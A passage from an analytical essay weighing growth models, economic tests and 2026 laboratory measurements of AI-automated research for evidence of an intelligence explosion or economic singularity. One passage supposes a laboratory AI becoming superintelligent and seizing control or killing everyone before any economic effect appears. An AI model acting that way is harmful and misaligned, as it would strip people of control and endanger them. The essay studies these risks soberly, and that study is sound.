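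The equation's outcome depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. If it can partly replace them, extra researchers keep helping, though each adds less, and p falls but may stay above 1. If every new idea needs a fixed number of experiments, progress can't outpace the supply of computing power for long, however able the researchers are. Past data are a poor guide to which case holds, because companies added staff and chips at the same time.

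Davidson and colleagues consider Bostrom's "fast" takeoff, which lasts minutes, hours or days, very unlikely because computing power is limited and training a new model takes about three months. They say that even a model with very aggressive assumptions gives a takeoff lasting months. MIRI similarly concedes that if a breakthrough needs a huge particle accelerator, building it may matter more than how fast the AI thinks. A chip shortage would still leave the other two explosions possible, because they produce better chips or more of them, but it would make the process slower and more visible.

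### The time it takes to go around the loop

The growth equation assumes that each improvement starts to help with the next one immediately. Ord examines what happens when there is a delay. AI systems improve in generations, and he calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time.

In the column for p = 1.5, the continuous equation makes ability infinite after four years. The result changes if the system can use its improvements only once a year, when a new model replaces the old one. Each year it gains 0.5·I^1.5, where I is its ability at the start of the year, so its ability is about 8.8 after four years. With a new model every three months, it is about 40 after four years and about 1,270 after five. In both cases the percentage growth rate keeps rising, but ability is finite at every date.

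No formula makes ability infinite at a finite date if generations have a minimum length, as with the chip factory that held back the speed explosion. Ord proves that ability reaches infinity at a finite date only if two conditions hold. The generation times must shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period, and the gains must add up to infinity. Both conditions hold even if each generation adds the same fixed amount, as long as it takes half as long as the last. If generation times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, ability never becomes infinite, however large the gains, because those times add up to more than any finite period.

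Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but only a small part of AI progress comes from such tools. Improving pretraining, the long first stage of training, takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

Even in a model without generations, faster-than-exponential growth need not reach infinity. If dI/dt equals I·log(I), growth is double exponential, as in Kurzweil's model of computing. Starting from 2, with time in years, I is about 168 after two years and over a million after three, but it never becomes infinite. This formula could apply if each researcher's output rose slightly with the number of colleagues. The equation with a fixed p can't produce this kind of growth, so modelers who use only that equation treat every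 rising growth rate as a path to infinity. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. The measure would never reach infinity if that pattern continued, even though its growth looks explosive.

He considers a different sequence plausible. Progress starts out exponential, at a rate set by the speed of human research. As AI takes over, the loop gets shorter and the growth rate climbs. When the loop can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and later it levels off at some ceiling. Only the middle stage is faster than exponential. A curve fitted to that stage could give a date when growth becomes infinite, but it would stop applying before then.

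### A test that depends on the scale

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, want to make runaway growth something a laboratory can test for. Their main result restates the growth equation as a pair of limits. If ability always rises at least as fast as a·I^p, with p above 1, it reaches infinity no later than t*. If it never rises faster than that with p at or below 1, and a stays bounded, it never reaches infinity. (They also give a bound for systems that start below the level where the first condition applies, but the formula as printed gives a negative number of years.)

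They add limits set by electric power, memory and bandwidth. One comes from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, so a fixed power supply limits how much computing a system can do per second. This alone doesn't rule out infinity, because a cleverer system might gain more ability from each computation, so the proof also needs a limit on how fast that gain grows.

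To apply the test, a laboratory plots the speed of improvement against ability, both on logarithmic scales, and takes the slope as p. Jafari and colleagues claim that this slope stays the same when the laboratory changes its scale for ability, but even adding a constant to every score changes it. Suppose that p is 1 and ability is 1, and a second laboratory uses a scale on which every score is 9 points higher, so it measures the same ability as 10. A 1 percent rise on its scale is 0.1 points, which is a 10 percent rise on the original scale and therefore raises the speed of improvement by 10 percent. The second laboratory would therefore find a slope of 10.

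The scale they recommend has a more basic problem, which is that ability measured on it can't become infinite. The scale records how close a system's errors on a fixed set of benchmarks have come to the lowest possible level, so it has a maximum. It does allow infinitely fast improvement at a finite level, which the framework also counts as a singularity.

Real measurements of AI progress show the same difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction cut the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index, and its *AI capabilities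 progress has sped up* puts the same two models at about 126 and 150. GPT-5's published score is therefore about sixty times GPT-4's on METR's scale and 19 percent higher on Epoch's.

METR's trend looks roughly exponential, so fitting the growth equation to it gives a p of about 1. Epoch's index has risen in roughly a straight line since 2024, by about 15 points a year, which gives a p of about 0. These results don't conflict, because the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line. We can't infer much about self-improvement from either exponent, because companies have been spending more on chips and researchers, and exponentially growing spending can produce an exponential trend even if AI contributes nothing to its own design.

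Thorstad asked anyone who rejected his evidence of linear gains to supply a metric that shows consistent exponential growth. METR's horizon is such a metric, and it measures performance, unlike a count of transistors. But the proportionality thesis also requires a system with twice the intelligence to be about twice as good at designing AI, and a doubled horizon doesn't imply this. A model that can finish four-hour programming tasks, when its predecessor could only finish two-hour ones, might be far better at research or only slightly better.

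Ord raises a further objection to using the time horizon as I. The horizon resembles the average time a machine runs before it breaks down, which is infinite if the machine never fails. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's collection, but a system could reach that and still be poor at learning from few examples or at original work. METR's current tasks also extend only to 16 hours of human work, so they can't track the trend beyond that.

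Some conclusions don't depend on the choice of scale. If two scales always rise without limit together, as a quantity and its logarithm do, then either both reach infinity at t* or neither does. For example, if dI/dt = I², then B, the logarithm of I, follows dB/dt = e^B and reaches infinity on the same date. But whether growth is exponential, and the value of p, can change with the scale. If one scale has a maximum, growth can reach infinity on the other scale but not on that one. Generation time doesn't depend on the choice of scale, since it is measured in months, and Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report it.

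### When the growth stops short of infinity

The equations supply most of what the verbal argument for an intelligence explosion lacked. In the Forethought version, the growing quantity is effective compute, and it grows faster than exponentially if research returns more than one doubling for each doubling of input. AI systems drive this growth by doing the research, and later the manufacturing, that produces better AI systems. The case for an accelerating software explosion would be much weaker if AI systems took over the research at a leading company and successive doublings of software efficiency kept taking longer while the supply of chips stayed steady. A short run of faster doublings would be weaker evidence in its favor, because many different growth laws allow a temporary speed-up.

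These models still don't supply a threshold. An infinite value would have marked a definite date, but none of the modelers expects one in reality. The models instead describe a large, temporary speed-up, and how large depends on what we compare it with. Davidson and colleagues estimate that effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year, so the full 10^12-fold increase available to a software explosion equals twelve years of progress at that pace. They equate it with about four advances as big as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Twelve years of progress in one year would be astonishing, but it would be finite, and we can ask what AI systems could do at the end of it.

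Ord thinks that even a tenfold speed-up that didn't change the shape of the curve would be dangerous, because society would face a decade's worth of new AI capabilities every year. Thorstad's example of a bottleneck, in which nine-tenths of the work speeds up and the rest doesn't, also limits the overall speed-up to tenfold. Ord and Thorstad could therefore agree about the arithmetic and still disagree about whether to call the result an explosion.

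A temporary speed-up can still count as a singularity in the historical sense, but its proponents have to say what will be different afterwards, and they can't infer that from effective compute. Narayanan and Kapoor already allow for runaway research on AI methods, so even a completed software explosion would not refute them unless its effects also spread quickly outside the laboratories.

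## Economic tests for an approaching singularity

If gains in AI research spread outside the laboratories, they should show up in economic statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus worked out what to look for, dating the singularity to the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year. A journal version appeared in 2021.

Nordhaus starts by noting that cheaper computing need not raise growth much. The cost of a standard computation fell by about 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2012, while the American economy grew at its usual pace. People need goods other than software, and most production needs labor, energy and materials as well as information. The effect on growth therefore depends on how easily information can replace other goods and inputs as it gets cheaper.

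### Elasticity of substitution

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily people replace one good with another when relative prices change. If one good becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another and people use 2 percent more of it relative to the other, the elasticity is 2. If they use half a percent more, it is 0.5. At an elasticity of 1, the extra quantity offsets the lower price, so the split of spending between the two goods stays the same.

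Nordhaus uses an economy with two goods, which he calls information and handicrafts. In a simple example, a household spends half its budget on each, and then the price of information halves. With an elasticity of 0.5, the household buys about 1.4 times as much information relative to handicrafts, so information's share of the budget falls to 41 percent. With an elasticity of 2, it buys four times as much, and the share rises to 67 percent. The table continues the example through ten halvings. The last column assumes that productivity rises by 10 percent a year in information and not at all in handicrafts.

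| Elasticity | Information's share after one halving | After ten halvings | Growth of total consumption by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 3% | 0.3% a year |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 5% a year |
| 2 | 67% | 99.9% | 10% a year |

In the first row, information becomes a thousand times cheaper and almost stops mattering, because the household spends nearly everything on goods that never improve. This is an extreme form of "cost disease", which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. In the last row, growth rises but cannot exceed 10 percent, the rate of the faster sector.

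Growth can go higher if the substitution happens in production. In Nordhaus's second model, labor and information capital together produce everything, and people invest a constant fraction of output in more capital. If the elasticity is above 1, capital gradually takes over from labor, until the growth rate is close to

h + s·Y/K,

where h is the yearly improvement in information capital, s is the fraction of output invested, Y is output and K is the amount of capital. As capital improves, Y/K rises by h every year, so the second term grows exponentially. Output therefore follows a double exponential, like computing power in Kurzweil's model.

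As Hanson observes in *Failed Singularity Model*, growth in this model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. The model includes no machines that design better machines. With an elasticity of 1.25, a constant labor supply, and capital that improves by 10 percent a year, growth becomes explosive only after about 70 years. Capital's owners eventually get nearly all the income, but wages are rising by 200 percent a year by year 80. If the elasticity is below 1, output per person stagnates despite the same progress in computing.

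### The seven tests

Nordhaus looked for signs of either process in American data, with one test for consumption and six for production.

| What should happen before a singularity | What the data showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts to goods whose prices fall fastest | From 1929 to 2012 it shifted slightly the other way | Against |
| Productivity growth rises | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight decline | Against |
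| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | It rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | For |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | The yearly fall slowed from 1.5% in the 1990s to 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Against |
| Capital grows much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly | Against |
| Information capital rises towards 100% of all capital | It rose, from a low level | For |
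| Wage growth accelerates | It slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Against |

The two positive results don't suggest that anything is imminent. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80 percent. If the share kept rising at its rate since 2000, that would happen around 2100. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. His figures for information equipment and intellectual property add up to 4.6 percent of private capital in 1960, 9.1 percent in 1990 and 10.1 percent in 2012, so most of the rise came before the internet.

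Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that official statistics miss much of what digital technology produces. Nordhaus replies that businesses buy about three-quarters of information technology, and that its benefits to them already appear in their measured output. Consumers' purchases of information technology amount to about 2.5 percent of GDP. Nordhaus calculates that if statisticians understate productivity growth in that share by 10 percentage points a year, they understate growth in the whole economy by 0.025 points, but the correct figure is 0.25 points. That error is noticeable beside average productivity growth of 1.3 percent, but much too small to hide a singularity.

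Mismeasurement affects the two positive tests least, because both compare sums of money and need no adjustment for quality. Nordhaus considers these two perhaps the most useful of the seven, so counting five negative results against two positive ones somewhat overstates the case against a singularity.

A more serious problem is that his projections assume gradual substitution. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson pictures human tasks as land and machines as a rising sea. Each rise floods a few tasks and makes the remaining ones more valuable, so wages usually go up. But if many jobs lie on a plateau, one more small rise could flood most of them at once. The elasticity would then jump, with little warning from earlier trends.

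Participants in an online discussion, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, also objected that Nordhaus relies on a fairly small amount of recent data. One participant still counted the tests as evidence against an early singularity, which seems right. The tests are good evidence that the gradual process in Nordhaus's model had not progressed far by 2014, but much weaker evidence about what happens once machines can do most jobs.

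### What has changed since

Some of these indicators have moved since Nordhaus wrote. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output per hour in American business has grown by about 2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent over the previous business cycle. But the average since 1947 is 2.1 percent, so growth has only returned to about its long-run rate. *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, from the think tank FAI, finds similarly little change in the growth of total output. Real GDP growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, after the pandemic recession.

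AI probably explains little of the improvement up to 2024. By the highest estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, workers used generative AI for only 3.5 percent of working hours in August 2024. If it made those hours a quarter more productive, output per hour would rise once, by 0.9 percent.

Capital's share of income has risen further. Labor's share of income in American nonfarm business fell to 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. That leaves about 46 percent for capital, as Nordhaus defines it. At his rate of 0.47 percentage points a year, capital's share would reach 80 percent in the late 2090s, so his projected date has hardly changed. Most of labor's decline came between 2000 and the early 2010s, too early for today's AI to be the main cause.

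AI is clearly behind the jump in investment. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information equipment and software made up about 4 percent of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth. The 92 percent figure exaggerates the effect, because some of the equipment came from abroad and imports don't add to GDP. Building a data center also raises GDP whether or not the finished center makes anyone more productive.

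Computing prices have moved in both directions. The price of using a language model of a fixed, modest ability fell more than 200-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. But contract prices for memory chips more than doubled between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, as data centers bought up the supply. AI caused both changes, and the rise in memory prices is the opposite of the fall in capital prices that Nordhaus's test requires.

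### Hanson's growth modes

Nordhaus's data cover less than a century. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) uses estimates of world output over two million years and finds three modes of exponential growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by foraging, every 909 years after farming took over around 5000 BC, and has doubled about every 15 years under industry. Hanson's curves have an average error of under 2 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola, though they have more adjustable parameters.

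Hanson defines a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends", followed by uneven and very rapid change. By this definition, the arrivals of farming and industry were singularities. He thinks another may come if machines can do most mental work as well as people. Companies could make machine workers much faster than people can raise children, and each worker would get cheaper as computing did. A faster-growing economy would then use more computers and improve them sooner. He says this forecast doesn't require machines to become more intelligent than people.

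His article for IEEE Spectrum puts the two past speed-ups at about 250-fold and 60-fold. If the next one is similar, he writes, the world economy will double in between a week and a month. But dividing the current doubling time of 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. His range fits only if we start from 6.3 years, the doubling time that industry eventually reaches in his preferred model.

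In this model, industry is still taking over from farming, with the halfway point in 2020, which implies world growth of about 5.5 percent a year in the early 2020s. Actual growth has been around 3 percent. Hanson's simpler model, a sum of exponentials, has done better on past data. Fitted only to figures up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000. Output actually grew 37-fold.

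The forecast of a next mode rests on two transitions, or three if we follow Hanson in counting the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode. Two ratios give us almost no basis for judging how much a third might vary, or whether there will be one. The timing is even less certain, since Hanson's model puts the next transition anywhere from 1976 to 2120, depending on which feature of past modes he assumes will repeat. The division into modes is also open to dispute. Holden Karnofsky points out in *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* that continuous acceleration could also have produced the modern phase of growth. Hanson himself says only, in the abstract of a later version of his paper, that history "weakly suggests" a mode in which output doubles in days.

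### Growth of 30 percent a year

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) sets a clearer threshold. It defines growth as "explosive" if gross world product, the total output of all countries, rises by more than 30 percent in a year. At 30 percent a year, the world economy doubles about every 32 months.

His argument explains both why growth accelerated for thousands of years and why it stopped accelerating. If a country duplicates every factory and worker, its output doubles without new ideas, because any number of factories can use the same design. If it also has better ideas, output more than doubles. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Around 1880, families in rich countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer, which ended this feedback. Income per person in the leading economies has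 grown by about 2 percent a year since then.

The same change ended von Foerster's population curve. Davidson argues that AI could restore the loop, because companies could use extra output to build more AI workers. He puts the chance of sufficiently advanced AI this century at more than 30 percent, and the chance that it would then lead to explosive growth at more than a third. The chance that both happen is therefore more than 10 percent.

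Most economists appear to give it a much lower chance. In the survey that Davidson cites, every expert was at least 90 percent confident that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year, on average, up to 2100. He replies that the organizers showed the experts only twentieth-century growth rates and never asked about AI. This complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the experts would have changed their minds.

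Some object that 30 percent growth is far outside experience, since even China's economy never sustained much more than 10 percent. Davidson answers that growth rates of 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent around 1900 were also unprecedented. This keeps us from ruling out 30 percent but gives no reason to expect it.

The objection from essential tasks is stronger. In a 2017 model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, one essential task that nobody can automate is enough to prevent explosive growth. In Nordhaus's terms, the elasticity of substitution between that task and the rest is below 1, so that task takes up a growing share of the economy as everything else gets cheaper. Davidson accepts that a few such tasks could hold growth back, for instance if people want human carers. He hopes that companies could reorganize work to avoid them, and notes that partial automation could still raise growth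 for a while. He thinks regulation, slow experiments, scarce materials or some other obstacle is less likely than not to keep growth below 30 percent.

FAI's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticizes the mathematics of the models Davidson uses. In these models, full automation removes labor from the equation, leaving only inputs that people can keep accumulating. Growth then depends on whether an exponent is above or below 1, much like p in the equation for self-improvement. FAI therefore calls the explosion a trivial consequence of the model's assumptions. Davidson makes a similar complaint about his opponents, because most models that explain steady exponential growth also need a parameter to take one exact value. Neither argument shows how completely AI can replace labor, which was also Nordhaus's question.

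Davidson agrees that Nordhaus's results are a reason to doubt that explosive growth will come before about 2040, but he thinks they show little about later decades.

### Is an economic break a singularity?

Nordhaus, Hanson and Davidson can answer most of the five questions with figures that statistical agencies already publish.

| Question | Nordhaus | Hanson | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which quantity? | Economic output | World output | Gross world product |
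| Which growth law? | Double exponential, if the elasticity stays above 1 | A jump to a faster exponential | Faster than exponential, until limits intervene |
| Which mechanism? | Information capital replaces labor | People mass-produce human-level machine workers | Output buys AI workers, who produce more ideas and output |
| Which threshold? | 20% a year | Output doubles within weeks or months | 30% a year |
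| What would refute it? | Computing gets cheaper while capital's share falls | World growth stays near 3% well beyond 2120 | Growth stays below 30% for decades after AI can do nearly all work |

The answers to the last question are inferred from each argument, since none of the three gives a date at which he would give up. But growth of 30 percent a year would be hard to mistake for ordinary growth. If it came soon, Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's economic effects to take decades, would have to admit they were wrong about the speed.

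The kind of singularity that Good and Chalmers describe could happen without an economic break. A machine in one laboratory could become far more intelligent than people before it produced anything for sale, and if it then seized control or killed everyone, GDP might never rise. An economic break could also happen without an intelligence explosion, since billions of machines no more intelligent than an ordinary engineer could produce Hanson's next growth mode.

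Thorstad is therefore right to separate the economic versions from the one he attacks. He calls them "weaker economic claims" that are highly contentious but deserve serious consideration. They are weaker because they don't require superintelligence. But an intelligence explosion could happen without explosive economic growth, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. A decade of ordinary GDP figures counts against Nordhaus's gradual process, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI systems are close to improving themselves.

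## Milestones and measurements for automated AI research

Evidence about whether AI systems are close to improving themselves has to come mainly from the companies that build them. Almost no such evidence existed in 1985, when Ray Solomonoff, who had spent his career on the mathematics of inductive inference, tried to predict the stages of AI development and how long each would take. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) takes the 1956 Dartmouth summer meeting, where the modern field began, as milestone A and lists six more.

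| Milestone | What it requires | When |
|---|---|---|
| B | A general theory of problem-solving | 1 to 50 years from 1985, more likely 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | As little as 5 or 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it learns | As little as 5 or 10 years after B |
| E | Near-human problem-solving in fields such as mathematics and science | A few years after C and D |
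| F | The capacity of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E |
| G | Many times that capacity | About 11 years after F |

He calculated the last interval from a pair of equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is yearly spending on machine researchers, as a fraction of what it would cost at the start to match the whole human community. Then

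dc/dt = R·x and d(ln x)/dt = A·c.

Spending adds machine researchers, and computing gets cheaper faster when more researchers work on it. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, so that a community of constant size would double computing power per dollar every four years. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

When c is large, the squared term dominates, so this is the self-improvement equation with a returns exponent of 2, and c becomes infinite at a finite date. That takes about 11 years if R is 0.1 and about 21 years if R is 0.01, so spending a tenth as much only roughly doubles the time.

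Solomonoff expected ten thousand machines with the computing power of a human brain to cost $100 million by about 2025. With spending of $10 million a year from then on, his equations reach infinity around 2036. He thought such infinities usually mean the equations have broken down, but that growth of at least a hundredfold, his milestone G, was very likely. A community of machines at that level could produce advances like relativity, rockets, lasers and computers all in a single year.

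His hardware forecast has held up well. He put the cost of one brain's worth of computing at about $10 million in 1985, which falls to about $10,000 by 2025 if the cost halves every four years. By Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power, about 30 RTX 4090 graphics cards would match it at 8-bit arithmetic. The cards cost about $48,000 in late 2022, or roughly $17,500 in 1985 dollars.

The order of Solomonoff's milestones has held up less well. He thought Milestone B, a general theory of problem-solving, was the most critical bottleneck, but language models can now read almost any English text without anyone having found such a theory. He allowed that something "superficially like Milestone E" might come without it. Because he dated every later milestone from B, readers could disagree about whether his timeline has yet to start or started years ago. Milestone C is equally open to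 interpretation, because a program that tunes one setting of its successor and a system that designs the whole successor both "usefully work" on self-improvement.

### Interns, researchers and levels

OpenAI also names stages and gives dates for them. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*, Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that the company might plausibly have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had the intern-level assistant.

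OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher would work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI's description of the automated researcher includes no number. People remain in charge under both definitions, so even the 2028 system could qualify without sustaining its own improvement.

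OpenAI measured how its own staff use AI agents, programs that can carry out multi-step tasks. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. The median researcher used over $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices. The agents' success rates, as judged by an AI classifier, generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty.

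However, running time is an input, so an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach still adds a full workday to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly notes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human 4 to 8 hours, and those tasks are shorter than the longest ones in OpenAI's definition of an intern. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

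Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research work AI does. Its index, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

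Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records and concluded that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5, where a system would find a problem, then develop, test and deploy a solution by itself.

Anthropic made these measurements of its own work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate work produced by AI systems is risky. A scale with only a few levels can also make progress look more sudden than it was. If much of the work was just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved a lot of it up to AL4.

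The index doesn't measure speed either. Suppose the percentages are shares of working time. If the work Claude leads now took no time, and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. If the work at AL3 also went twice as fast, the figure would be about 2.4. But if Claude took as long as the people it replaced, research would go no faster.

### From more work to faster progress

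People use figures like these to support three different claims: that AI does research tasks, that AI speeds up research, and that the speed-up is self-reinforcing. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures are good evidence for the first claim. An optimist can accept it and also expect research to go faster as a result, as it did when computers replaced slide rules. Only a self-reinforcing speed-up would be an intelligence explosion. Observers already disagreed in July 2025, when the Georgetown research center CSET held a workshop on the subject. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes some who expect full automation and others who see the use of AI in research as a "mundane extension" of existing software tools.

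More output in one part of research need not speed up the whole. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic now struggle to review code as fast as Claude produces it, so review has become the bottleneck. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't increase as fast as its measurements do. Its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but they also had far more computing power than in 2025.

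The overall effect is hard to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this takes evidence from inside the laboratories. Staff are one obvious source, but METR (2026) criticized the survey Anthropic used in its February risk report because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and the framing was flawed. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a large speed-up before full automation.

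METR later examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded in a report of 5 November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that this conclusion rests on Epoch AI's capabilities index, where the scores of Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at about twice the rate of the previous year and a half (uncertainty interval 1.3 to 3 times). METR thinks that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration.

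This is the best evidence so far that AI speeds up research. Outsiders made the estimate, and it surprised many of them. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. As recently as September, the system card Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. thezvi reckons the doubling came several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But part of the evidence is not public, and he says someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace was unchanged apart from a single jump.

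A doubled pace also doesn't show that AI caused the doubling. Suppose AI accounts for just over half of the extra progress, and more chips and staff account for the rest. Without AI, Anthropic would be going almost 1.5 times as fast as before, so AI multiplies its pace by a little over 1.3. If AI accounts for all of the extra progress, the multiple is 2. METR's central estimate is consistent with both. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra nevertheless thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy.

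### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

The pace of AI research could double and then stay at that level. An intelligence explosion requires the resulting progress to raise the pace further, by more than extra chips and staff would.

Two hypothetical laboratories both work at twice their old pace. The first stays at that pace. At the second, each year's worth of progress, measured at the old pace, makes research 50 percent faster. After six months, the first has made one year's worth of progress and the second about 1.3, and METR's uncertainty interval is wide enough to include both. After a year, they have made 2 and about 4.1 years' worth, and the formula for the second reaches infinity after about 15 months. Measurements from late 2026 therefore can't distinguish a single large gain from a strong feedback loop, but another year of them might. thezvi says that a naive extrapolation puts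 full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That may prove right, but the extrapolation assumes the feedback loop exists.

METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part that matters most here. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap. He added that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

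OpenAI has unintentionally provided some evidence about whether computing power is a bottleneck in AI research. In August it restricted work on its new Astra model, and within a week the computing power assigned to training and experiments on models of that class fell by 59 percent. Increased work on other models offset about 85 percent of that fall, which suggests that researchers had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on. If so, extra AI researchers would soon be waiting for chips too.

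Mohamed El Louadi, who teaches management in Tunis, proposed a direct test of the feedback loop before any of these figures came out. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), he argued that if models increasingly automate their own improvement, each gain should take less human effort and computing power. He found instead that annual spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so gains had to shrink as models approached the maximum.

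El Louadi's test is also flawed because total effort in a feedback loop can rise with every gain, as the machines supply more and more of it. A better test would hold the supply of chips steady, count human effort separately, and use a measure without a nearby ceiling. He also wrote that AI progress had shown no acceleration that would suggest machines were improving themselves, but METR's findings now count against that claim.

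His claim that no system has kept improving itself without people is better supported. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, after reviewing recent experiments. They distinguish weak self-improvement, in which a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed method, from strong self-improvement, in which it also gets better at improving itself. They find no deployed system that has convincingly achieved the strong kind. Programs that criticize and revise their own answers usually stop improving after a few rounds, and even systems that rewrite some of their own code depend on tests that people designed. This doesn't contradict METR, because Anthropic's loop includes both people and machines, which can speed up together even if neither could alone.

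Zhang and colleagues also revive an idea of von Neumann's that is much more definite than the remark in Ulam's obituary, because it includes a mechanism and a threshold. While studying machines that build copies of themselves, von Neumann concluded that there is a critical level of complication below which each machine can only make simpler ones. Above that level, he wrote, the process can "become explosive", because each machine can make others more complex than itself. Zhang and colleagues think that language models may have a similar threshold, and that a system would need to simulate its own workings to cross it. But nobody has a measure of a language model's complexity, so they can't put a number on the threshold.

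### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. They told participants that an intelligence explosion means AI developing better AI, which does the same "faster and better than the last time", until the process sustains itself without people. By this definition, the result is exponential growth. But if each round is faster than the last and brings a bigger improvement, growth is faster than exponential, so even a definition written for experts leaves the growth law unclear.

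Seventeen of the 25 participants expected a broadly similar path, in which AI first speeds up individual researchers, then handles parts of projects while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research cycles. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but sixteen had technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned limited computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two said the hard part is telling good ideas from bad ones, because machines can already produce many of both.

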